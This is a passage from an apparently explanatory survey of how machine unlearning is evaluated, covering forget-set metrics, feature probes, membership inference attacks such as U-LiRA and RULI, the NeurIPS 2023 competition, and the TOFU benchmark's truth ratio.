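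A small average gap can be nearly meaningless when the forget set is random, because the original model may already have a small gap before any unlearning. In Li and colleagues' first test, the original model's accuracies differ from the retrained model's by 9.9, 0 and 0.3 points, an average gap of 3.4 points. Masked small gradients (MSG), a method that resets some weights and then trains on the retain set, had a larger gap of 7.6 points. An average gap is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's gap for comparison.

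### Run time

Researchers usually report run time relative to full retraining on the same hardware. Li and colleagues found that L-CODEC, which chooses the weights to change separately for each forgotten image, took 8.2 times as long as retraining. SISA with five shards took 96.5% as long, as expected with 1,000 random deletions. Amnesiac took 39% as long but had to store 428 gigabytes of weight updates from the original training run.

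A method can also be fast because it changes the model very little. One method based on second derivatives of the loss took only 1.2% of the retraining time, but the model still labelled the entire forget set correctly, and its test accuracy was almost unchanged.

### Comparing outputs picture by picture

Two models with the same forget accuracy can make their mistakes on different pictures, or give the same labels with very different confidence. A finer measure adds up the differences between the probabilities the two models give to each label. But two models retrained without the forget data also differ from each other, so comparing an unlearned model with just one of them can be misleading.

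Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, compare whole distributions instead. Their measure, the KL divergence of margins (KLoM), starts from the margin, which expresses how strongly a classifier favours the correct label over the others. For a given picture $x$, let $P_x$ be the distribution of margins among retrained models and $Q_x$ the distribution among unlearned models. Then

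$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x) = \int P_x(m)\,\log\frac{P_x(m)}{Q_x(m)}\,dm.$$

The result is zero if the distributions are identical. If both are bell curves of the same width and their centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, the result is $d^2/2$, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 and a shift of three gives 4.5. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile separately for forgotten, retained and unseen pictures, because an average could hide a few pictures on which unlearning went badly.

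Measuring each picture separately matters because each has its own target. Gradient ascent should stop when the loss on a forgotten picture reaches the loss that a retrained model would have. That loss will be low for a typical aeroplane and higher for a strange one, and the operator doesn't know either value. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. In a blog post, Georgiev, Park and colleagues plot individual pictures during a run of SCRUB, which trains a model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set. Some pictures overshoot their target before others have reached theirs, so no single stopping point is right for all of them. Forget accuracy may not show this, because overshooting on some pictures can cancel out undershooting on others.

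KLoM also detects a failure that some tests based on membership inference miss. A classifier that answers at random treats forgotten and unseen images alike, so an attacker cannot tell them apart, but its margins differ greatly from those of retrained models.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) see the same example differently in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. They point out that a network with fresh random weights contains nothing from the forget set, so a test that such a network fails must measure something besides leftover information. KLoM in effect measures forgetting and utility together. Georgiev and colleagues do allow other reference models, as long as these are useful and were never trained on the forget set.

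### Planting an error through the forget set

Goel and colleagues prefer a test that looks for an effect only the forget set could have caused. Their interclass confusion test works as follows:

1. Choose two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and take the same number of training pictures from each.
2. Swap the labels, so that these cats are labelled "dog" and these dogs "cat".
3. Train the original model on the whole dataset, including the mislabelled pictures.
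4. Make the mislabelled pictures the forget set and run the unlearning method.
5. Count how often the unlearned model still takes cats for dogs or dogs for cats.

The last count is the targeted error, which includes only cats classified as dogs and dogs classified as cats. A model that guesses at random among ten classes has an error of 90% but a targeted error of 10%. Targeted error on the mislabelled pictures shows whether the model still retains the false labels, and on new pictures of cats and dogs it shows whether the confusion has spread.

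Goel and colleagues checked how sensitive the test is by retraining only the last few layers of a 110-layer network. When the forget set was a whole class, retraining just the final layer gave the same forgetting scores as retraining the entire network. When it was 4,000 mislabelled cats and dogs, the network still confused the two classes after the final layer was retrained, and the confusion faded gradually as they retrained more layers. The earlier layers evidently still carried information from the forget set, which the whole-class test had not revealed.

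The test also shows that unlearning can require a model to learn something. Suppose half the pictures in each of two classes have the wrong label. The original model cannot tell the classes apart in new pictures, but a model retrained on the correctly labelled half can. An unlearning method has to give the original model this ability, which is difficult without access to the retain set.

Researchers have to corrupt the data before training, so they cannot use the test on an existing model. Goel and colleagues add that nobody has defined a passing score for real datasets, and that passing would not prove that the model can forget other kinds of data.

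### Looking at the features

Comparing weights directly can be a poor check for information that survives in the earlier layers. Goel and colleagues prove that two networks can have almost the same weights and test error yet differ greatly in fairness and in resistance to manipulated inputs. In Li and colleagues' results, two models that had forgotten 1,000 aeroplane images were equally far from the retrained model's weights, but one had a test accuracy of 91.5% and the other 82.4%.

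It is more useful to look at features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from a picture. The last layer only weighs these numbers to produce a score for each class, so a method could stop a model from predicting "aeroplane" by changing that layer, while the features still distinguish aeroplanes from everything else.

A linear probe tests whether a model's earlier layers still hold information about the forget set. Researchers freeze those layers, train a new last layer on all the data, including the forget set, and measure forget accuracy again. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to several methods that forget whole classes. The table below gives forget accuracy with the probe for four of them, all of which had reduced ordinary forget accuracy to 5.5% or less. Random labels trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, SalUn does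 the same but changes only selected weights, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
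| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

High probe accuracy is evidence of leftover information only where it exceeds the retrained model's accuracy, shown in the second row. The retrained model never saw the forgotten class before the probe, but it still scores 77.4% on CIFAR-10 because features learned from birds and ships also help to identify aeroplanes, and the probe learns the label from the forget set itself. For a single class of CIFAR-100, the retrained model scores higher than all four unlearned models. Probe accuracy clearly exceeds the retrained model's for the 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet.

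Gao and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They reran the same methods but allowed them to change only the last layer. With random labels on CIFAR-10, forget accuracy was zero and accuracy on the retained classes was 93.4%, compared with zero and 92.9% when every layer could change. Most of the other methods gave similar results. Changing only the last layer leaves the original model's features intact, so forget and retain accuracy cannot show whether a method has altered the features.

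They also explain how the last layer does this. Late in training, the features of each class cluster around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as the average. After unlearning, this alignment remains for the retained classes but not for the forgotten one. In an idealised case, they prove that gradient ascent makes the forgotten class's weights point in the opposite direction.

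As a remedy, Gao and colleagues fix each class's weights to the average of its features, which forces an unlearning method to change the features themselves. Combined with the UNSIR method, this lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%, far below the retrained model's 77.4%. They count the gap as an improvement, but under the usual definition of unlearning, where the goal is to match the retrained model, it is an overshoot.

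### Similarity on a larger dataset

Kim and colleagues asked the same question of a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, from which they removed 100 of the 1,000 classes at random. They compared features with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, one computes how similar every picture's features are to every other picture's, and arranges the results in a table. If $K$ and $L$ are two models' tables after centring, then

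$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two models represent the same pattern of similarities between pictures. All the unlearned models were closer to the original model than to the retrained one. Changing every layer produced much the same features as changing only the last layer, in agreement with Gao and colleagues.

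Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn had the opposite problem. They left features that resembled neither the original model's nor the retrained model's, and retain accuracy fell to between 11% and 20%, compared with 76% for the retrained model. Random labels and SalUn had both scored well on CIFAR-10, so success on a small dataset is weak evidence of success on a large one.

The similarity results are harder to interpret than they look, because the original and retrained models already had a CKA of 0.88. A network trained on 900 classes develops much the same features as one trained on all 1,000. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the 100 classes most similar to those in another dataset, such as one of household objects, so that few close substitutes remained. Pseudo-labelling, a method that relabels the forgotten pictures, kept its high accuracy score in this harder test, but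 its feature score fell as the number of forgotten classes rose from 100 to 300.

That feature score multiplies CKA by a measure of how well the features work on other datasets, again relative to the retrained model. Applying the formula to Kim and colleagues' figures for the original model gives about 0.81. Fine-tuning on the retain set also scores 0.81, and SCRUB scores 0.60. The original model, which has unlearned nothing, thus scores higher than several of the unlearning methods, and a low score may reflect damaged features more than leftover information. Kim and colleagues combine the feature score with their accuracy score, on which the original model scores very poorly, so the combined score does penalise a model that has unlearned nothing.

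### Measuring individual records

CKA describes a whole set of pictures, whereas a deletion request may concern one person. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compare the features of each record in the unlearned and retrained models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Their main measure is

$$M_2 = \underset{x \in D_f}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \mathrm{sim}(x) - \underset{x \in D_r}{\mathrm{median}}\ \mathrm{sim}(x).$$

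A negative $M_2$ means that forgotten records match the retrained model less well than retained records do. Cosma and Finke tested four methods on ten tabular datasets, such as medical and credit records, with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. On average, all four methods passed the usual checks on outputs, but $M_2$ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and statistically significant in 10.

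The differences are tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047, and depend on the choice of a median. A few retained records match the retrained model poorly, which pulls their mean below their median. Subtracting a median from a mean can then give a negative result even if the two groups are alike. When Cosma and Finke used means for both, 5 of the 12 results changed sign, and the number significant on a simpler test fell from 12 to 3. They report that independently retrained models can reach the expected value of zero, but the finding still looks fragile. They also report finding no way for an outsider to exploit these traces in a classifier that outputs only its answers.

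A second measure, $M_4$, doesn't need a retrained model. It takes each forgotten record's similarity to its closest retained record and ranks it among the corresponding similarities for retained records. A score of about 0.5 means the forgotten record's similarity is typical of retained records. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the score was already near 0.5 before any unlearning, so by this measure there was nothing for unlearning to remove.

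The results for faces were very different. Cosma and Finke trained a network to classify gender from photographs of 158 people, then tried to remove every photograph of certain individuals. With the smallest forget set, $M_4$ was 0.94 before unlearning. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left it between 0.70 and 0.91 across the forget sets, while SCRUB reduced it to 0.24 on the smallest. These results suggest that the network had learned to group pictures by person, although it wasn't trained to. But on the tabular data, retrained models deviated from 0.5 in much the same way as unlearned ones, so a high score doesn't by itself prove that a method has failed.

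### Why one trained model is not enough

Many evaluations train one original model and run each unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, show what this leaves out. Let $Z$ be a score such as forget accuracy, and $S$ the random seed used to train the original model. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

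$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Z \mid S]\big) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid S)\big].$$

The first part comes from differences between original models, and the second from randomness in the unlearning. Repeated runs on one original model provide no information about the first part.

For a deterministic method such as SSD, the second part is zero. Running it eleven times on the same model gives the same score each time, which can be mistaken for reliability. When Lanyon and colleagues ran each method once on each of eleven original models, the scores of SSD and a related deterministic method varied more than those of the randomized methods. Using a single original model can also exaggerate the variation if unlearning is unusually erratic on that model. Lanyon and colleagues did repeated runs on only one original model per dataset, so their results don't show how often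 the usual practice misleads.

### Why the rankings disagree

Cadet and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and network, using ten training seeds. MSG came joint first for retention deviation and was in the best group for eight of the nine combinations. Convolution transpose (CT), which flips the filters in the network's convolutional layers and then trains on the retain set, was in the best group for seven. Both methods had finished in the top five of the NeurIPS competition.

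The same two methods, MSG and CT, do badly in *MUBox*. After the model forgot 1,000 random pictures from CIFAR-10, its test accuracy was 84.2% with MSG and 65.6% with CT, compared with 92.9% for the retrained model. Tuning is the most likely explanation for the disagreement, because *MUBox* used the settings from each method's original publication, whereas Cadet and colleagues tried 300 settings for each method in every combination. CT's retain accuracy in *MUBox* was only 66.6%, which would be consistent with too little training after the flip. However, the forget sets also differed, at 2% of the training data in *MUBox* and 10% in Cadet and colleagues' study, so the two studies can't establish whether tuning caused the disagreement.

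Run times don't include tuning. MSG was on average 5.3 times as fast as retraining, so 300 trial runs take about as long as retraining the model 57 times. The search also scored each setting by its distance from the retrained model's accuracy, which an operator would know only after doing the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. An operator could reuse the settings, but they may not suit the next request. In *MUBox*, a method called boundary shrinking left test accuracy at 93.2% after forgetting 1,000 random pictures, but at 82.8% after forgetting 1,000 pictures of aeroplanes.

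Rankings also don't show how large the differences are. On CIFAR-100, the 18-layer network had a test accuracy of 38% after MSG, compared with 55% for the retrained model. MSG also tied for first in Cadet and colleagues' ranking for resistance to membership inference, but in each of the nine combinations some other method did at least as well on both criteria and better on one.

Plain fine-tuning on the retain set tied with MSG for retention deviation. Cadet and colleagues used only random forget sets, and the retrained model still classifies much of such a set correctly. When Gao and colleagues used fine-tuning to unlearn a whole CIFAR-10 class, the model still classified 48% of that class's images correctly.

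## Membership inference as a test of forgetting

Accuracy on the forget set describes the set as a whole, but a person who has asked for deletion may want to know whether anyone can still tell from the model that their record was in the training data. Membership inference tests this directly and is probably the most common way to score approximate unlearning. The score depends heavily on the strength of the attack, and for years most evaluations used weak attacks.

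### The guessing game

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) describe the test as a game. A tester trains a model, makes it unlearn the forget set, and then flips a coin to choose either an example from that set or one the model never saw. An attacker receives the example and the unlearned model and has to guess which kind of example it is. The attacker also knows the training and unlearning algorithms and has access to similar data.

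If the model's outputs on forgotten examples look just like its outputs on unseen ones, the attacker is right half the time. The unseen examples have to come from the same source as the forgotten ones, or the attacker could tell them apart without using the model. For instance, if the forget set contained every aeroplane, the attacker could label every aeroplane as forgotten. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) leaves the removal of whole classes out of its tests for this reason.

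Membership inference works because networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Unlearning can leave some of that extra confidence in place, or it can lower the model's confidence too much. If the model gives a photograph's label an extremely low probability, an attacker can infer that the photograph was deliberately unlearned.

### One threshold for all examples

The simplest attacks apply the same rule to every example, such as classifying it as forgotten rather than unseen if the model gives the right label a probability above 0.9. Hayes and colleagues call these population attacks. In their baseline version, the attacker fits a simple classifier to the unlearned model's outputs on half of the forgotten and unseen examples, then tests it on the other half.

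Using the same rule for every example works badly because some examples are easier than others. Suppose that models that never saw an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane give its label a probability of 0.98, and models that have unlearned it give 0.99. For a blurred photograph from an odd angle, the two figures are 0.20 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.9 always classes the ordinary photograph as unlearned and the odd one as unseen. The attacker therefore does no better than chance on either, even though unlearning has left the odd photograph's probability at three times what it should be.

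### A separate test for each example

A per-example attack asks how models usually respond to this particular photograph. Hayes and colleagues adapted the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), a standard test of privacy in ordinary training, and called the result U-LiRA. To test one photograph, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train many models on random samples of data that include the photograph, and make each model unlearn it. Privacy researchers call such practice models shadow models.
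2. Train as many shadow models without the photograph.
3. Record the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the correct label, and convert it to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This spreads out the values near 0 and 1, so that a bell curve usually fits them better.
4. Fit one bell curve to the values from the first group, with mean $\mu_f$ and variance $\sigma_f^2$, and another to the values from the second group, with mean $\mu_u$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$.
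5. Put the photograph to the model under test, convert its probability in the same way to get a value $o$, and compare the heights of the two curves at $o$:

$$P(\text{forgotten}) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}.$$

6. Guess "forgotten" if the result is above one half.

Suppose the forgotten curve is centred at 3 and the unseen curve at 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model under test gives the label a probability of 0.95, $o$ is about 2.94, and the formula gives an 87% probability that the model has unlearned the photograph. After perfect unlearning the curves would coincide, and the result would be 50% whatever probability the model gave the label.

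If the curves are exact, comparing likelihoods in this way catches at least as many of the forgotten examples as any other rule based on the same value with the same rate of false alarms. But the curves are estimates, and real values don't always follow a bell curve.

### From error rates to epsilon

A false positive here is an unseen example that the attacker calls forgotten, and a false negative is a forgotten example that the attacker misses. Triantafillou and colleagues rearrange the inequalities that tie these rates to $\varepsilon$ into an estimate:

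$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

An attack with a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 1% misses 80% of the forgotten examples, so FNR is 0.80. With $\delta = 0$, the first term is $\ln(0.99/0.80)$, or 0.21, and the second is $\ln(0.20/0.01)$, or 3.0. The estimate of $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the two, about 3, which is a very loose guarantee.

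Balanced accuracy, the average of the attack's success rates on forgotten and unseen examples, makes the same attack look harmless. It is $(0.20+0.99)/2$, or 59.5%, while random guessing would score 50%. But with 1,000 examples of each kind, the attacker would label 200 forgotten examples and only 10 unseen ones "forgotten", and about 95% of those labels would be correct.

A different attack could reach 59.5% balanced accuracy by being right 59.5% of the time on both kinds of example. Its $\varepsilon$ would be only 0.38, and it could not be used to identify anyone with much confidence. Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish a slight risk to everyone from near-certain exposure of a fifth of the people who asked for deletion, so privacy researchers prefer to report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, usually 1%.

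### What the stronger attack found

Hayes and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. They trained 256 networks, each on a random half of the training pictures, and made each network unlearn 40 different sets of 200 pictures from one class, which produced 10,240 models. Half served as shadow models and the other half as targets. For each picture, the attacker had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

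Without any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse, a method that trains on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero, reduced the population attack's accuracy to below 55%, which is close to guessing. Against the same methods, U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large, even though the population attack had the advantage of training on outputs from the model under attack.

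The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. An attack that takes little compute may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, although it is a poor measure of how much any of them leaks.

More troubling, every method made some individual forgotten pictures easier to identify than before unlearning. Many retained pictures also became easier to identify, including over half of them with SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse and nearly 70% with NegGrad+. These methods all train further on the retain set, which probably makes the model overfit to it. Fulfilling some people's deletion requests can therefore reduce other people's privacy, and a test of the forget set alone would miss this.

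Hayes and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 examples of their own, which were random strings, invented private facts and false answers. The model memorised all 300. They had it unlearn one type at a time, either by gradient ascent or by further training on the retained data. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for every type except the random strings.

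The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of further training on the retained data. After ten passes they were as easy to detect as before unlearning, because the model by then gave them conspicuously low probabilities. The test was somewhat unfair to the methods because the comparison models had trained on none of the 300 examples, whereas a true retrained model would have trained on the 200 that nobody asked to remove. Those 200 may account for part of the difference.

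Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this in the random-string experiment. They stopped unlearning each string once its probability fell to the average among models that weren't trained on it. The probabilities of many of these strings kept falling anyway, because unlearning the others affected them too, and U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

### Testing the most exposed records

Hayes and colleagues chose their forget sets at random within a class. Naderloui and colleagues argue that random selection still understates the danger, because models barely memorise most examples. Their framework, RULI, first runs an ordinary membership attack to find the examples a model memorises most. It then puts these into a forget set alongside well-protected examples and scores the attack only on the most memorised ones. RULI also replaces the bell curves with smoothed histograms, which can take any shape.

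The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 90 shadow models. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set. The true positive rates (TPR) are at a 1% false positive rate. The last column applies the formula for $\varepsilon$ to the exposed targets.

| Method | Accuracy, random targets | TPR, random targets | Accuracy, exposed targets | TPR, exposed targets | Implied $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
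| ℓ1-sparse | 48.0% | 1% | 53.4% | 1.9% | 0.6 |
| SCRUB | 51.8% | 3% | 68.3% | 8.5% | 2.1 |
| GA+ | 54.8% | 7% | 68.5% | 22.8% | 3.1 |
| NegGrad+ | 52.8% | 4% | 72.4% | 18.5% | 2.9 |

The attack is almost equally accurate against SCRUB and GA+, but it confidently identifies far more of the exposed examples after GA+. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from one run with a few hundred unseen targets, where a 1% false-positive rate is only a handful of false alarms. Over ten runs, the attack identified an average of 11.8% of the exposed examples after SCRUB.

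Most of the increase came from the choice of targets. In the ten-run comparison, U-LiRA's true positive rate against SCRUB was 1.1% on random pictures from one class and 8.6% on exposed pictures. Switching from U-LiRA to RULI on the random pictures raised the rate only to 1.7%. Against ℓ1-sparse, RULI did no better than U-LiRA on the exposed pictures. Naderloui and colleagues used their own version of U-LiRA, so the comparison between the attacks is less certain than the effect of the targets.

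RULI also separates two comparisons that U-LiRA combines. Unlearning changes a model's answers on unseen examples too, so a retrained model's answers on those examples are a poor guide to an unlearned model's. To measure privacy, RULI compares unlearned models' answers on forgotten examples with their answers on unseen ones. To measure what Naderloui and colleagues call efficacy, it compares the unlearned model's answers on forgotten examples with a retrained model's answers on unseen ones.

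Privacy and efficacy results can differ widely. For ℓ1-sparse, the true positive rate was 1.4% for privacy and 23.3% for efficacy. An attacker could hardly tell which pictures the model had forgotten, but the model clearly didn't behave like a retrained one. The formal definition of unlearning concerns the efficacy comparison, but the $\varepsilon$ values in the table measure only how well a method hides who asked for deletion.

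The four unlearned models were also less accurate than the retrained model on exposed pictures in the retain set. They labelled an average of 65% correctly, compared with 96% for the retrained model. Naderloui and colleagues also found leakage in small language models. After GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m had unlearned short word sequences, the true positive rate reached 54% in the worst case, which implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.

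Testing on exposed records suits a privacy guarantee, which should hold for the people most at risk. But the typical deletion request doesn't involve such records, so a benchmark that reported only those results would make every method look worse than it is for most users.

Researchers usually introduce a new attack by showing that it beats earlier ones, but the models and data differ from paper to paper. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a common set of tests to 21 attacks and defences. Its benchmark, PrivUB, covers 10 unlearning methods, 11 datasets and 10 model architectures. Besides membership inference, it includes attacks that reconstruct training data or extract knowledge from the model, and it measures leakage from the retain set as well as the forget set. Qian and colleagues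 report significant privacy risks in current methods and call for stronger defences.

### The NeurIPS competition

The 2023 NeurIPS competition also used a per-example test. Its model was an 18-layer network that sorted faces into ten age groups, with 96.4% accuracy on new photographs. The forget set was about 2% of the training data, and nobody pictured in it also appeared in the retain set. Entrants submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models. The organisers kept their attacks secret so that nobody could design a method to defeat those specific attacks.

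The organisers ran each entry 512 times on the same original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. They scored forgetting in four steps:

1. For one forgotten photograph, collect the probability of the correct label from all 1,024 models and convert it as in U-LiRA.
2. Try many rules for telling the unlearned models from the retrained ones. Some rules use one threshold, and others use two and ask whether the value lies between them.
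3. Compute $\hat{\varepsilon}$ for each rule and keep the largest, since unlearning should withstand the strongest attack.
4. Award points that halve with every further 0.5 of $\hat{\varepsilon}$, and average them over the forget set.

A photograph with an $\hat{\varepsilon}$ of 3.2 received a sixty-fourth of the points of one below 0.5. Some methods produced values with the same centre as the retrained models' values but a narrower spread. No single threshold can separate such values well, so rules with two thresholds were necessary. The number of models also limits what the test can detect. With 512 of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1 in 512, so $\hat{\varepsilon}$ cannot exceed about 6.2 unless a rule separates the two groups perfectly.

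The organisers then multiplied the average points by the accuracy ratios for the retain and test sets.

Most of the top entries first erased something and then repaired the damage by training on the retain set. One entry, Seif, added random noise to the weights. Kookmin reset the 30% of weights in the convolutional layers that had the smallest gradients. Fanchuan pushed the model towards giving every age group the same probability for a forgotten face. Sebastian reset the smallest 99% of the weights, which gave it the best forgetting score but also the largest deduction for lost accuracy.

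Triantafillou and colleagues concluded that the field was making progress because several entries beat established methods such as SCRUB and SalUn. They tuned the established methods on the competition's own score to make the comparison fairer, but the entrants had spent weeks improving their results on that score. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, only some of the top entries kept their lead after light tuning. The entry called Sebastian did best without tuning, while the organisers found no settings that worked well for another entry, Fanchuan.

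They also found that the usual accuracy gap on the forget set was a poor substitute for their score, because methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. Some photographs were hard to unlearn with any of the twelve methods they examined, but the hardest photographs were largely different for the two methods with the best forgetting scores.

Nearly all the forgotten photographs in the competition came from the most common age group, so it barely tested forgetting for rarer groups, where other researchers have found higher leakage. The organisers also started every run from one original model to save computation, but when they later used many original models, Fanchuan's forgetting score rose noticeably. The order of the methods was otherwise stable whether the test used more or less computation.

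### Giving retraining a perfect score

A model retrained without the forget set should get the best possible score on a test of forgetting. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) shows that ordinary membership tests don't guarantee this. In one of its comparisons, where higher scores meant better forgetting, SalUn scored 0.488 and retraining scored 0.479.

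This can happen because attacks have biases. Some pictures look like training data to an attacker whether or not the model trained on them, and by chance the forget set may contain more of these than the unseen pictures do. Tu and colleagues borrow a remedy from cryptography, where researchers measure an attacker's advantage as the difference in its behaviour between two situations.

The SWAP test uses two equal-sized groups of pictures, A and B. The tester trains a model on the retain set and A, unlearns A, and records how much more often the attacker calls a picture from A forgotten than one from B. The tester then repeats all of these steps with A and B swapped. The advantage is the absolute value of the average of the two differences, and the score is 1 minus the advantage.

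Retraining gives the same kind of model both times, because neither A nor B is in the retain set. If the attacker labels 60% of A and 50% of B as forgotten when given such a model, the first difference is $+10$ points and the second is $-10$. The average is zero, so retraining scores exactly 1. Two random splits could not replace the swap, because the same picture could be in the forget set both times, and an attacker could then gain an advantage by always labeling it as forgotten, without looking at the model.

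On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.993, SSD 0.888 and the original model 0.587. Retraining only the last layer scored 0.576, no better than the original model. The original model's score is surprisingly high for a model that has forgotten nothing, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to the weakness of current attacks.

They also prove that a certified method must reach a minimum score, which for $\delta = 0$ is

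$$\frac{4}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} - 1.$$

This falls to zero when $\varepsilon$ reaches $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and the theorem guarantees nothing beyond that point. In the experiments, scores fell as $\varepsilon$ rose, as the theorem would suggest. This trend is useful evidence that the score behaves sensibly, but it cannot confirm the theorem because the smallest $\varepsilon$ tested was 50.

The SWAP test corrects the attacker's bias without making the attacker stronger. It also averages over the forget set, and the experiments gave every picture equal weight, so the score could be good even if a few people remained badly exposed. The framework allows a tester to give sensitive records more weight. The score measures only forgetting, so utility has to be measured separately.

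### When the attack fails

An attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, so a failed attack may just mean that the attacker chose the wrong method. Hayes and colleagues show this with an artificial case where the values for the forgotten examples form two separate peaks. U-LiRA fits one wide bell curve over both peaks and is right about 58% of the time, while an attack that fits a smoothed histogram to the same values is right nearly 80% of the time. An unlearning method could therefore pass U-LiRA by changing the shape of the values without removing the traces of the data.

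Stronger tests take more computation. The most careful version of the competition's test used 1,024 models of each kind and repeated everything 20 times, which requires over 20,000 original models and as many retrained ones. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who had to do this for every request would be better off retraining. Testing a method only once would need less computation, but the result may not hold for other forget sets. RULI reduces the computation by using each shadow model for many targets. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 examples with RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with 270 times for U-LiRA.

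Even 36 training runs are infeasible for a large language model. The signal is also weaker because such a model is typically trained on most of its text only once or a few times, and any one passage changes it very little. The tests on PaLM 2 and GPT-2 avoided both problems by fine-tuning on small datasets with repeated passes, 15 for PaLM 2. Naderloui and colleagues doubt that current membership tests fully capture what production language models leak.

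If an attack can barely identify training examples in the original model, its failure on the unlearned model is no evidence of forgetting. A membership score for a language model therefore needs to be reported with the scores for the original and retrained models. MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning memorised text, includes the comparison with the retrained model in its privacy-leakage score.

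## Forget quality in the TOFU benchmark

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) scores forgetting by comparing one unlearned language model with one retrained model, which avoids the many training runs that per-example membership attacks need. The motivating case in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget it. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

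### Two hundred invented authors

Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. In a first trial, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and their book titles were full of words like "echoes" and "whispers". For the final version, Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance and supplied title words from real books, which made the biographies more varied.

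Researchers make the original model by fine-tuning an existing language model, such as Llama-2-7B, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs. Five passes in batches of 32 take 625 training steps. Maini and colleagues measured the result with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score from 0.36 to 0.98.

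The benchmark has three standard forget sets, containing 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. They cover 2, 10 and 20 authors, or 40, 200 and 400 questions. For each forget set, the remaining authors form the retain set.

Because the authors are invented, a model's pretraining text should not mention them, and everything the model learns about them comes from the fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore produce a model that was never trained on the forget set by repeating only the fine-tuning, on the retain set. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nullify* that this takes roughly five hours on one GPU for a model with about 7 billion weights. If the authors were real people, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining as well. TOFU's retrained model starts from the same pretrained weights as the original model, not from scratch, but this doesn't affect the comparison as long as those weights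 hold no information about the authors.

### The truth ratio

For each question, GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style. For a question about which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, the paraphrase names historical fiction and one wrong answer substitutes romance. The test uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact original wording, and a model could lose that wording while keeping the fact.

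Let $q$ be the question, $\tilde a$ the paraphrase, $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_5$ the wrong answers and $|a|$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

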